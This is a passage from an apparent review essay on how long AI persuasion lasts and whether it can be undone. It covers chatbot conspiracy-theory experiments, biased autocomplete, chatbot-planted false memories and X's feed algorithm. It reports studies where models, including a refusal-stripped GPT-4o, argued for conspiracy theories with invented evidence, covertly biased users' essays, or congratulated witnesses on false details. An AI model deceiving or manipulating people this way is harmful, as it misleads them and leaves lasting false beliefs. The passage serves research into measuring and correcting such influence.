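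*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) measured people's moral views two weeks after they talked with one of two models. One model favoured duties and rules, and the other favoured whatever has the best consequences. Among 60 people who had talked with the rule-based model, the shift in moral views had partly faded, but their views remained above the starting level. Among 64 who had talked with the other model, the shift had not faded significantly. The paper suggests that persistence may depend on the type of moral principle. This is weak evidence for such a difference, because in groups this small, one decline can reach statistical significance and the other narrowly miss it even when the true declines are the same.

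*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) measured even less decay. In this study of 400 people, a reflective conversation with an AI raised their willingness to accept that they might be wrong, and retention after 14 days was 1.02. But the confidence interval for the change over those 14 days is wide enough to include losing about half of the effect or gaining a similar amount. The study detected no decay, though it could easily have missed decay as fast as any in the political experiments.

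A conversation with an AI may also leave people with lasting doubt rather than a new opinion. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 tried either to strengthen or to weaken their views on issues such as housing and immigration. It made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but couldn't make them more confident. This may be because people with firm opinions have little room to become firmer. People who are less sure of a view may still hold it, and they might be easier to persuade back.

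A University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), measured attitudes on more occasions than any of the other studies: immediately after the conversation, and one, seven and eighteen weeks later. Participants discussed legal markets for kidneys, or free trade, with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that appealed to consequences, duties, emotions or stories. Every approach changed attitudes at first, and most of the change remained after a week, but by week seven only stories had a detectable effect. When the thesis pooled the groups, however, some change was still detectable at eighteen weeks. This is probably because a larger sample makes a small effect easier to detect, which is a reason not to conclude that only stories last.

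*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) also found that an effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation remained three weeks after a secondary experiment.

The table lists the studies that allow an estimate of the share remaining. It includes Corbett and Tangen's experiment on misconceptions about psychology for comparison.

| Study | Topic | Sample | Wait | Retention |
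|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Conspiracy theories | 2,190 recruited | 2 months | About 100% |
| Corbett and Tangen | Misconceptions about psychology | 375 recruited | 2 months | 57% |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | British policies | GPT-4o users who answered both surveys | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | US presidential candidates | 84% returned | Over 1 month | About 33% |
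| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | British policies | 2,782 (69%) returned | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgements | 47 of 53 returned | 2 weeks | About 100% |
| *General Intellectual Humility* | Intellectual humility | 400 recruited | 2 weeks | 102% |

### Half-lives and floors

It is tempting to turn a one-month result into a forecast. Suppose 39% of an effect remains after 30 days, the middle of the range that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found. The simplest assumption is exponential decay, in which the effect loses the same fraction of whatever is left each day. Retention after $t$ days is then

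$$R(t) = e^{-kt}, \qquad k = \frac{-\ln 0.39}{30} \approx 0.031 \text{ per day}.$$

If the effect decays at a constant rate $k$, it halves every $\ln 2 / k$, or about 22 days. After 90 days, or three 30-day months, about 6% of it remains ($0.39^3$). On this assumption, a conversation in June has practically no effect on an election in November.

But the effect might instead fade to a floor and stay there. If $f$ is the share that never fades, then

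$$R(t) = f + (1 - f)\,e^{-kt}.$$

This equation has two unknowns, and a single follow-up provides only one measurement, so any floor between 0 and 39% fits. With a floor of 35%, for example, the rest of the effect has a half-life of about a week, and 35% remains after 90 days, compared with 6% if the floor is zero. Both forecasts match what the researchers measured at one month.

The ten-month result helps narrow down how the effect declines, though using it means combining two studies with different models and participants. A steady 22-day half-life would leave about 1% of the effect after five months and less than 0.01% after ten. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found 14%, with an interval from about 3% to 26%, so neither that half-life nor a floor as high as 35% fits. A floor near 14% would fit both studies if the rest of the effect halved about every 17 days. A decline that continues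 but keeps slowing, as forgetting often does, would also fit both. One such curve is $R(t) = 1/\sqrt{1 + t/5.4}$, where $R(t)$ is the share of the effect left after $t$ days.

| Days after the conversation | Steady half-life | Floor at 14% | Slowing decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 80% | 78% | 66% |
| 30 | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 90 | 6% | 16% | 24% |
| 300 | Under 0.1% | 14% | 13% |
| 730 | 0% | 14% | 9% |

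The last two curves are nearly the same at one month and ten months, when the existing data were collected. They differ at one week, at three months and after two years. A useful study would therefore measure attitudes immediately, then after one week and after one, three and twelve months, and again at two years if the budget allows, with a control group each time.

Randomly assigning each participant to one follow-up date would be better than questioning everyone on every date. Repeating a question can remind people of the conversation or encourage them to stick to their last answer, and either would make the change look more durable than it is.

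Sample size is the harder problem. In the one-month follow-up on ten policies, the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, was about 0.5 points. Under the three curves, an initial effect of 8.8 points would shrink to 0.5, 1.4 or 2.1 points after 90 days. Neighbouring curves would be hard to tell apart with a standard error of 0.5. Halving that error would take about four times as many people, and the differences would then start to be clear.

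All of these curves describe averages. A retention of 14% could mean that everyone keeps a seventh of their change, or that one person in seven keeps all of it and the rest return to their old views. The difference matters to someone worried about lasting influence. If the change fades quickly in some people and slowly in others, the average decline also slows over time, even if each person's own change has a steady half-life.

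### Compared with human persuasion

Persuasion by humans fades too. The human persuaders in the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues included ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. Together they moved attitudes by 7.3 points at first. Months later the effect was 0.4 points and no longer detectable. This was 5% of the original effect, compared with 14% for the AI models.

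The estimate for human persuaders is too imprecise to show that AI persuasion is more durable. Its interval runs from −1.1 to 1.9 points. If the human persuaders had kept the same share of their effect as the AI models, about 1.1 points would have remained, well inside that range. The AI models were still 1.5 points more persuasive at the follow-up, but this lead could come entirely from their larger initial effect.

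Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues saw no sign that the AI's persuasion faded faster than the debaters', although so little of either effect was left that they could have missed a moderate difference. Faster fading was plausible because psychologists have found that attitude change tends to be less lasting when people scrutinize the arguments less. People talking with an AI may have had less chance to think of objections, since the AI models sent replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

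Field research on human persuasion gives mixed results on how long the effects last. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The effects of television advertising seem to fade much sooner. Alan Gerber and colleagues varied the timing of advertisements in a campaign for governor of Texas and found a strong effect on voters that had largely disappeared a week or so later. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018) found that newspaper opinion articles had effects that lasted at least a month.

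On this evidence, an AI conversation about policy resembles an opinion article more than a television advertisement, perhaps because both set out reasons at length. The 200-word message in the 2025 experiment was practically a short opinion article, and about half of its effect remained after a month. Doorstep canvassing is a much looser comparison. Broockman and Kalla's canvassers met people in person and asked them to draw on their own experience of being judged, while the canvassers who competed against AI typed messages to strangers about policy.

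### Why corrected beliefs might last longer

Conspiracy beliefs stayed down for two months, while policy attitudes lost most of their shift in one month. Corrected beliefs don't always last, and the benefit of a short fact-check can mostly disappear within two weeks. But the effects of the chatbot corrections in both two-month studies lasted better than those of the political conversations, for several possible reasons.

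One possible reason that corrections last longer than political persuasion is that a correction supplies new information, whereas a political argument often changes which considerations come to mind. Someone who learns how engineers explain the collapse of a tower has new evidence about whether it was a controlled demolition. Someone who hears that a rent cap would help young families probably knew this already and also knows some of the objections. They think mainly about the families for an hour or so, and then they remember the objections. If this is right, a short reminder of the argument should restore much of the lost attitude change.

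The evidence for this explanation is weaker than its plausibility suggests. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that political conversations persuaded best when the model filled them with checkable claims. These conversations contained plenty of information, yet more than half of their effect still faded. The Waterloo thesis found that a vivid memory of the conversation predicted attitude change but an accurate memory of the argument did not. People may keep the impression that there was a good case for something after forgetting the argument.

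What people hear after the conversation could matter just as much. A person who gives up a conspiracy theory will keep hearing the new belief confirmed by most newspapers, teachers and relatives. A Trump supporter who warms to Harris during an election campaign goes back to the same friends, news and advertisements, most of which favour Trump. If so, the difference in how long these changes last is due more to people's surroundings than to their minds, and a false belief induced by a chatbot should fade faster than a true one.

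Nobody has tested that prediction properly, since researchers cannot ethically leave people with the false beliefs. Worryingly, it also would not hold for someone whose friends and feeds already favour a conspiracy theory, because they would reinforce the false belief.

What the researchers told participants in the debriefings may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of study. Learning that the model was trying to persuade you gives you much more reason to distrust its argument for a rent cap than to distrust evidence that you can check and that turns out to be true.

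An experiment could separate these explanations without leaving anyone with a false belief. Researchers could pick a policy on which informed people disagree and have the same model argue for it with some participants and against it with others, using the same kind of argument. They would also record which side each participant's friends and usual news sources favour. If surroundings matter most, shifts towards the view favoured around a participant should last and shifts away from it should fade. Sending a random half of the participants a one-line reminder before the final survey would show how much of the effect had faded only because people had stopped thinking about the conversation.

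## Experiments that tried to undo AI influence

Few researchers have changed people's minds with an AI and then tried to change them back, and their results conflict. After a chatbot persuaded people to take a conspiracy theory more seriously, a second conversation rebutted the chatbot's claims, and people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But people whose attitudes shifted while they wrote with biased autocomplete kept their new attitudes even after researchers told them about the bias.

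### Rebutting the case for a conspiracy theory

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they felt uncertain about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with a model that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory.

Everyone who heard the case for the theory had a second conversation. The researchers told them that the model had misled them, and gave a new copy of the model the full transcript of the first conversation, including the instructions the model had been given. The new copy had to use its opening message to answer every incorrect point from the first conversation, and it also had to teach participants critical thinking tools for the future. Participants could send one to ten messages, and then rated the theory a third time.

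The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had trained to refuse almost no requests. Belief rose by 13.6 points during the conversation, fell by 19.2 after the correction and ended 5.8 points below where it began, a reversal ratio of about 1.4. (The researchers estimated these figures separately, so they don't quite add up.) The second experiment, with 814 people, used the standard GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. Belief rose by 11.9 points, fell by 15.4 and ended 3.2 below the start, a ratio of about 1.3.

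Corrections also reversed the effect in the fourth experiment, which used four of the most capable models at the time. Three of them raised belief by more than GPT-4o had: Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 by 23.2. GPT-5.2 mostly wouldn't argue for the theories.

All of these ratings came within the same session, and the researchers report no later measurement. Nobody knows whether the correction wears off faster than the original persuasion. If it does, more of the AI's influence could remain than the same-day ratings suggest. Suppose that, two months later, half of the 13.6-point rise would have remained without a correction, but only a quarter of the correction's 19.2-point effect remains. Belief would then be 2 points above where it started ($6.8 - 4.8$), even though the same-day reversal ratio was 1.4.

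The third rating also covered only the theory that the participant had discussed. In the first experiment, the case for one theory had also raised belief in other conspiracy theories, and trust in generative AI by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The correction may have left some of these changes in place, much as opinions about a person can persist after an accusation is retracted.

### What ending below the start means

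The correction was an argument against the theory, so it could have made even someone who had never heard the case for the theory less likely to believe it.

Comparing the corrected group with people who heard only the case against the theory gives a rough estimate of how much of the original effect remained. In the first experiment, belief fell by 12.1 points among people who heard only the case against. If the correction had erased the effect of the earlier conversation and then worked as well as an ordinary argument against the theory, the corrected group should also have ended about 12 points below their starting point. They ended 5.8 points below it. The 6.3-point difference might be what was left of the effect of the case for the theory, nearly half of its original size. In the second experiment, the same calculation gives 9.7 points remaining out of an original 11.9.

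This is far from proof that the influence survived, because the correction may have been a weaker argument against the theory. It could be as short as one exchange, and it concentrated on claims from the previous conversation. Testing this explanation would require a group that received the same rebuttals without first hearing the case for the theory. But a reversal ratio above 1 could occur even if much of the original influence remained and a second, opposite influence outweighed it.

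An automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories as false, so the overshoot was usually an improvement. But on a policy question like rent control, a correction that left people 6 points beyond their old view would be persuasion in the other direction.

Some of the drop may also have come from people giving the answers they thought they should. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that such compliance is rarely a serious problem in online experiments, but a rating taken two weeks later, in a survey that didn't mention the deception, would be more convincing.

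### Telling the model to use only accurate claims

In their third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues tried to prevent the harm instead. They again asked the standard GPT-4o to persuade people, but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for a theory then raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, statistically no different from before.

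The instruction worked partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations. Often, it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Across that 15%, belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as without the instruction.

True statements can still mislead. Most of the models' claims for conspiracy theories were accurate even without the instruction. In the second experiment, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average conversation. In the fourth, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief the most, although a smaller share of its claims for the theories were false (41%) than of Grok 4's (82%) or Gemini 3 Pro's (89%).

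People in the accuracy experiment also lowered their belief considerably after the second conversation, even though this kind of persuasion leaves less to retract. Supplying the context that a true but misleading claim left out may work about as well as retracting a false one.

GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can build something like the accuracy instruction into a model. Although the researchers had permitted it to invent evidence, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. But an instruction in the prompt doesn't protect people from a propagandist, who would leave it out.

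### Autocomplete with an opinion

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) describes a much less conspicuous way that AI changed attitudes. The 2,582 participants wrote short essays in an application resembling a word processor. Some of them saw AI suggestions for continuing the text that favoured one side.

In the first experiment, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing in education. For some, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words as they typed, always in favour of the tests, which they could add to the essay by pressing the tab key. A control group wrote without help, and another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), a report for PsyPost, puts the shift in attitudes at nearly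 half a point on a five-point scale. The scale has four steps from end to end, so this is about 12 points out of 100, similar to the effect of GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories. Reading the list had a weaker effect than writing with the tool. About 30% of the people with the tool accepted none of its words, but their attitudes also shifted.

For the second experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's attitudes weeks in advance. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4 supplied the suggestions. Their attitudes again moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the control group's didn't. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote didn't reduce the shift, and neither did debriefing others immediately afterwards.

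The autocomplete experiments could have missed a small reduction in the attitude shift, because the researchers divided participants among several groups. But a debriefing even half as effective as the rebuttals in the conspiracy experiments would have removed most of the shift. The autocomplete experiments also measured only short-term effects, so the shift might have faded later on its own.

### Discrediting the AI

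Other experiments help show what a warning can achieve. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Emily Spearing and colleagues gave 1,223 Americans a misleading article, written mostly by ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. A control group read something harmless. Participants then rated claims such as that lower taxes on corporations and high earners would ultimately help all of society.

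In the first experiment, some people read a passage beforehand about how AI systems absorb human biases and produce false information. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but they relied on the article about as much as people who hadn't read the passage. The standard disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes made no detectable difference either.

The second experiment added a debunking, and the article now included invented experts and statistics. After reading it, some participants read a 77-word note stating that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and summarising the main criticisms of the theory. Some had also read a longer passage against AI beforehand.

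The test statistics allow a rough estimate of how much each measure achieved. For groups of similar size, the square root of the F statistic, a measure of how clearly groups differ, is proportional to the gap between their averages. The misleading article differed from the control text with F = 37.51, and adding the debunking changed the ratings with F = 6.98, which gives

$$\text{reversal ratio} \approx \frac{\sqrt{6.98}}{\sqrt{37.51}} \approx \frac{2.64}{6.12} \approx 0.43.$$

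By the same calculation, discrediting AI in advance prevented about 30% of the article's effect, and combining this with the debunking prevented about 76%. Spearing and colleagues describe the combination as eliminating the article's influence, but about a quarter of the effect remained, an amount too small to distinguish statistically from zero. The debunking did not work significantly better than the advance passage, so each may have prevented part of the effect, with the two parts adding together.

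Discrediting a source after people have read its claims may work better. In *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) discredited sources just after people had read their false claims about fictional events. According to Spearing and colleagues, pointing out a source's conflict of interest or poor record reduced people's reliance on the claims. Those sources were people and media outlets, though, and participants didn't write the claims into their own essays.

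A warning can make an AI less persuasive if it gives people a personal reason to resist. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), GPT-4.1 talked with 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception they held, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0 to 4 scale. Agreement fell by only 0.86 points among people who had first read a message saying that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive beside a politician from the other side. The message reduced persuasion by 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%), and a shorter version without the photograph reduced it by 23%. Both had significantly more effect than a general notice that AI systems can be biased.

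People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. This suggests they were looking for objections, since people who dismissed the model as untrustworthy would more likely have stopped engaging. But the model's claims matched the views of most economists, and it had instructions not to deceive anyone, so the warning made people less likely to accept a correction. Attacking a source makes people resist its accurate claims as well as its false ones, which is a serious problem if the chatbot is also the best available source of corrections.

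General warnings have reduced an AI's influence in at least one other setting. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked participants to diagnose a fictional disease by judging whether images of tissue contained more dark or more light cells. A biased AI advised them on 60 images, and then they classified 25 without it. People who had read a general warning about AI errors and biases were less likely to carry the AI's bias into their own decisions, but they still made more errors than people who had never had AI advice.

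### Memories from a chatbot interview

An AI can also change what people think they saw. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. A "police chatbot" then questioned some of them. Five of its 25 questions contained false details, such as the robbers arriving by car when they had walked. If someone agreed with a false detail, the chatbot congratulated them and elaborated on it.

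Immediately after talking with this chatbot, people falsely remembered 36.4% of the planted details, compared with 10.8% in a control group that answered no misleading questions before the memory test. Among people who answered the same misleading questions in a plain survey, the figure was 21.6%. A week later, the chatbot group averaged 36.8%, so its false memories had not faded overall. The control group had risen to 20.4%, perhaps because the memory test itself had mentioned the false details. The gap between the groups shrank to 16.4 points, 64% of the original 25.6, only because the control group's false memories had increased.

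The researchers didn't try to correct these false memories, and it seems no other researchers have tried to correct ones planted by a chatbot. Debriefings have removed most false memories of invented childhood events, so explaining to participants where the false detail came from would probably help here too. But a false detail about a real event may be harder to remove than an invented event, because participants did see the robbery and have real memories of the rest of it.

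Conversation may be especially effective at planting false memories. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Discussing it with a misleading chatbot produced more false memories than reading a misleading summary.

### Why some corrections work and others fail

The table gives the share of each effect that a warning prevented or a correction removed.

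| Study | Source of influence | What researchers told people | Share prevented or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, first experiment | Conversation for a conspiracy theory | Rebuttal afterwards | About 140% |
| Costello and colleagues, second experiment | Conversation for a conspiracy theory | Rebuttal afterwards | About 130% |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Biased autocomplete | Bias warning before or after | None detected |
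| Spearing and colleagues, second experiment | Misleading article | AI makes things up (before) | About 30%, not significant |
| Spearing and colleagues, second experiment | Misleading article | Short debunking afterwards | About 43% |
| Spearing and colleagues, second experiment | Misleading article | Both of these | About 76% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Conversation against a misconception | AI is biased against your party (before) | 28% |

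The results may differ because specific rebuttals work better than general warnings, which leave people to figure out which of their own thoughts to discount. Timing doesn't seem to be the main reason, since specific rebuttals can also work in advance. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave American voters AI-written rebuttals of rumours about the 2024 election before showing them articles that repeated the rumours. These voters believed the rumours less than a control group did, both immediately and in a follow-up after the election.

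This explanation can't be complete, because Vicente and Matute's general warning also worked. But their participants could easily check the AI by looking at the cells. Spearing and colleagues suspect that their readers knew too little about trickle-down economics to find the flaws in the article, however much they distrusted it. A general warning may therefore help mainly when people can check the answer themselves.

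People may also find it harder to give up something they have written themselves. Psychologists have proposed that people may adjust their attitudes to match what they wrote, infer their attitudes from it, or find one side's arguments easier to recall. The weaker effect of the static list fits this idea. Yet the chemtrails participant also typed out support for the theory, including "we need to stand up to people in power", and still ended at 10 out of 100. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, people drafted a social media post about the theory before the correction, and the correction still worked. But most of those posts can't have committed them to much, since the conversations in favor of the theories barely changed what people said they would share.

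*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people who wrote with an opinionated AI assistant, suggests a subtler version of this explanation. The writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant largely determined which ideas they considered. Because the bias would lie in arguments that never occurred to them, writers who later heard that the assistant was biased could reread their essays, find nothing to object to and sensibly conclude that there was nothing to correct. This could also explain why people's attitudes shifted even when they accepted none of the suggested words. The study wasn't designed to establish causes, so this remains a hypothesis.

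Whether people notice the influence might also matter. Most people who used the biased autocomplete thought it was reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. A debriefing would do little for someone who thinks it describes other people. But the participants in the first conspiracy experiment hadn't noticed the deception either. They rated the model that argued for the theory about as impartial as the one that argued against it. The rebuttal may have succeeded because it made them aware of the deception by showing them exactly which claims had misled them.

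The experiments also covered different topics, which may be their most important difference. Whether aircraft spread mind-controlling chemicals is a question of fact, and without the invented evidence there is little reason to believe they do. Support for the death penalty is an attitude, and a person can accept that a tool pushed one side but still find that side's arguments good, so keeping the new attitude might be reasonable. A failed debriefing is therefore not always evidence that people can't overcome AI influence by reasoning.

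Williams-Ceci told Dolan that warnings might need to appear alongside the biased suggestions. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) provides some indirect support for this. In this randomised experiment, students had to justify in writing why they accepted an AI's suggested revisions to their academic work. They became better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, although some wrote only superficial justifications. But choosing suggestions more carefully may not protect people's attitudes if seeing the suggestions is enough to shift them.

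### An experiment that could settle it

No study seems to have combined different kinds of AI influence with different kinds of correction. In such a study, people who had used biased autocomplete would get a point-by-point rebuttal, and people who had talked with a chatbot would get only a notice of bias.

Researchers could use a subject such as fracking, which involves both disputed values and checkable facts, and measure everyone's views two weeks before the first session. One third of the participants would talk with a model that argued for one side, one third would write an essay with autocomplete that drew on the same arguments, and the rest would write without AI. Researchers would choose the side at random. All the arguments would be accurate but one-sided, so that nobody would leave the first session believing an invented claim.

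Each third would then split into three groups. One group would receive no correction, one would learn that the AI favoured one side, and one would receive a reply to each argument with the context that argument left out. People who wrote without AI would receive the same notice or reply, described as concerning a tool that other people had used. Their reactions to the reply would show how far it moves people whom the AI never influenced, a comparison that the conspiracy experiments lack.

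Another group would use autocomplete and then see their own ratings from before and after using it, next to the average change among people who wrote without it. If people fail to correct themselves because they don't believe they were influenced, this comparison should work better than the notice.

The researchers would measure factual beliefs and attitudes separately, on the same day, after two weeks and after two months. If a correction has to address specific content, the reply should work after both kinds of influence and the notice after neither. If people hold on to views more firmly after writing them down themselves, both corrections should work less well after autocomplete. If the main difference is between factual beliefs and attitudes, the reply should restore factual beliefs but leave attitudes largely unchanged after either kind of influence.

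The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, slightly more than the first conspiracy experiment implies, and that the researchers want to detect a 6-point difference between what a correction achieves after a conversation and after autocomplete. That comparison involves four groups. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold, each group needs

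$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 4 \times 20^2}{6^2} \approx 350 \text{ people}.$$

Ten groups would require about 3,500 people, fewer than Costello and colleagues recruited. If a third dropped out before the two-month survey, the researchers would have to start with about 5,250. Everyone would receive the full reply after the final survey.

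## Switching a feed algorithm on and off

Researchers can apply the withdrawal test to a feed algorithm by turning it off and seeing whether people change back. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in cooperation with Meta, which owns both. They moved consenting users from the algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends. Yet over three months, their political knowledge, the polarisation of their views on issues, and their dislike of the other party's supporters (affective polarisation) did not change significantly.

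Many people took this to mean that feed algorithms have little effect on politics. But years of loud concerts can damage someone's hearing, and three months of silence won't bring it back. Similarly, the users in the Meta experiment had already spent a long time with the algorithm. Let $E$ be the effect it had already had on them, and $r$ its retention after some time without the algorithm. If the algorithm has no further effect on the people who keep it, the experiment measures

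$$\text{gap between the groups} = E - rE = (1 - r)E.$$

The gap is zero if the algorithm never had an effect ($E = 0$), but also if it had a large effect that hasn't faded at all ($r = 1$). Switching the algorithm off can't distinguish between these cases, so researchers also need to switch it on for people who haven't been using it.

### The X experiment

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and off on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. X offered two feeds. In one, an algorithm chose and ordered the posts, including some from accounts the user didn't follow. The other showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. The researchers recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, recorded which feed they were using, and randomly assigned each person to one of the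 feeds for seven weeks. They paid people to stick to the assigned feed, and about 85% said they did so always or most of the time.

The final survey had 4,965 respondents. Of the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, 580 switched the algorithm on and 626 left it off. Of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, 1,841 switched it off and 1,918 kept it on.

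Switching the algorithm on moved an index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), compared with leaving it off. Switching it off had no measurable effect; the estimate was 0.02 standard deviations, also in a conservative direction. Neither switch changed party loyalty or affective polarisation.

The table gives some of the individual results at the end of the seven weeks. The first row shows how closely, on average, people's priorities matched Republican priorities (issues such as immigration, inflation and crime). The figures for followed accounts come from the 2,387 people whose follow lists the researchers could collect.

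| | Left off | Switched on | Kept on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on raised agreement with Republican priorities by 4.7 percentage points (0.7 to 8.7), agreement that the Trump investigations were unacceptable by 5.5 (0.8 to 10.2), and negative views of Ukraine's president by 7.4 (1.8 to 13.0). All three intervals are wide and two nearly reach zero, so the combined index is better evidence than any single question.

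People who switched the algorithm on ended up with roughly the same opinions that its long-standing users already held, and long-standing users who switched it off kept those opinions. We would expect this if the algorithm had changed its regular users' opinions before the experiment and the change had lasted. Costa, in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, asks what a few years of exposure could do if seven weeks can shift opinions. The table suggests that further years might add little, at least on these questions. But users had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups may have differed anyway.

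In *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026), Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, says the effects were small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks. They came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely changed, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (University of St.Gallen, 2026) suggests that party loyalty may take much longer than several weeks to change.

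### How followed accounts keep a change going

Gauthier and colleagues think the changes lasted because the algorithm altered whom people followed by changing which posts they saw. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 21% in the chronological one. For news organisations, the shares were 11% and 27%.

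People then followed some of these activists. Those who switched the algorithm on came to follow a larger number of conservative activist accounts than those who left it off, by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32). They didn't follow more liberal accounts, even though the algorithm also promoted liberal activists.

The last step is that people still follow these accounts after they turn the algorithm off. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a person follows, including those they found through the algorithm. The extension recorded both feeds, so the researchers could check what people would have seen with the algorithm off. After seven weeks with it on, people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had left it off, a difference of 9.0 percentage points (2.6 to 15.5). The two groups did not differ in this way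 before the experiment. This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from a small part of the sample, the 599 people who ran the extension at the end.

Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, another of the researchers, calls this a "ratchet effect" in T-invariant's *Social Networks*. A ratchet lets a wheel turn one way but not back.

The change therefore persists partly because of the accounts people still follow, and not only because of what is in their minds. Someone could forget every post they saw in July and still hold the same view in September because the same accounts repeat it every morning. This is a simple kind of hysteresis, since turning the algorithm off doesn't undo the follows it encouraged. Switching off is also an incomplete withdrawal test, because it removes the algorithm's recommendations but leaves much of the content that may be sustaining the change.

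The recordings support this. People who switched the algorithm off saw more posts from news organisations and fewer from liberal activists, but the share of conservative content in their feeds didn't change significantly. It isn't very surprising that their political views stayed the same.

But followed accounts may not explain all of the change in people's views. Switching the algorithm on led about 4 more people in every 100 to follow at least one conservative account, while 5 to 7 more in every 100 gave the conservative answer about Trump or Zelensky. This comparison would miss anyone who already followed conservative accounts and added more. Other people may have changed their minds after reading posts in the algorithmic feed, without following anyone new. The experiment can't show how long their new views would last without the algorithm.

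### Gaps in the evidence for persistence

No group in the X experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, though some accounts of the study suggest otherwise. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), a press release, states that the effects persist "even after users return to a chronological feed", and Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology writes that the new follows lasted after people switched back. Their conclusion combines results from different people. Users who had the algorithm switched on gained conservative views and follows, while users who had it switched off kept the views and follows they already had. A direct test would return a random half of the newly switched-on group to the chronological feed for several months.

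Combining the two groups is risky because they had chosen different feeds. People had to choose the chronological feed deliberately, and those who did were slightly older, more often had a college degree and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other, and the results held. But reweighting can only correct for differences that researchers have measured. People who reject the default may want more control over what they read, for example, and may react differently when they lose it. Perhaps the algorithm never affected the people who were content with the default, in which case there was no effect to reverse.

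The asymmetry is unlikely to be a fluke. Judging from the published estimates, if switching the algorithm off had an equal and opposite effect to switching it on, a discrepancy as large as the one in the attitude index would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. It is unclear whether the algorithm's influence persisted or the two groups responded differently. The levels in the table fit persistence well, but they would also make sense if the default group was slightly more conservative to begin with.

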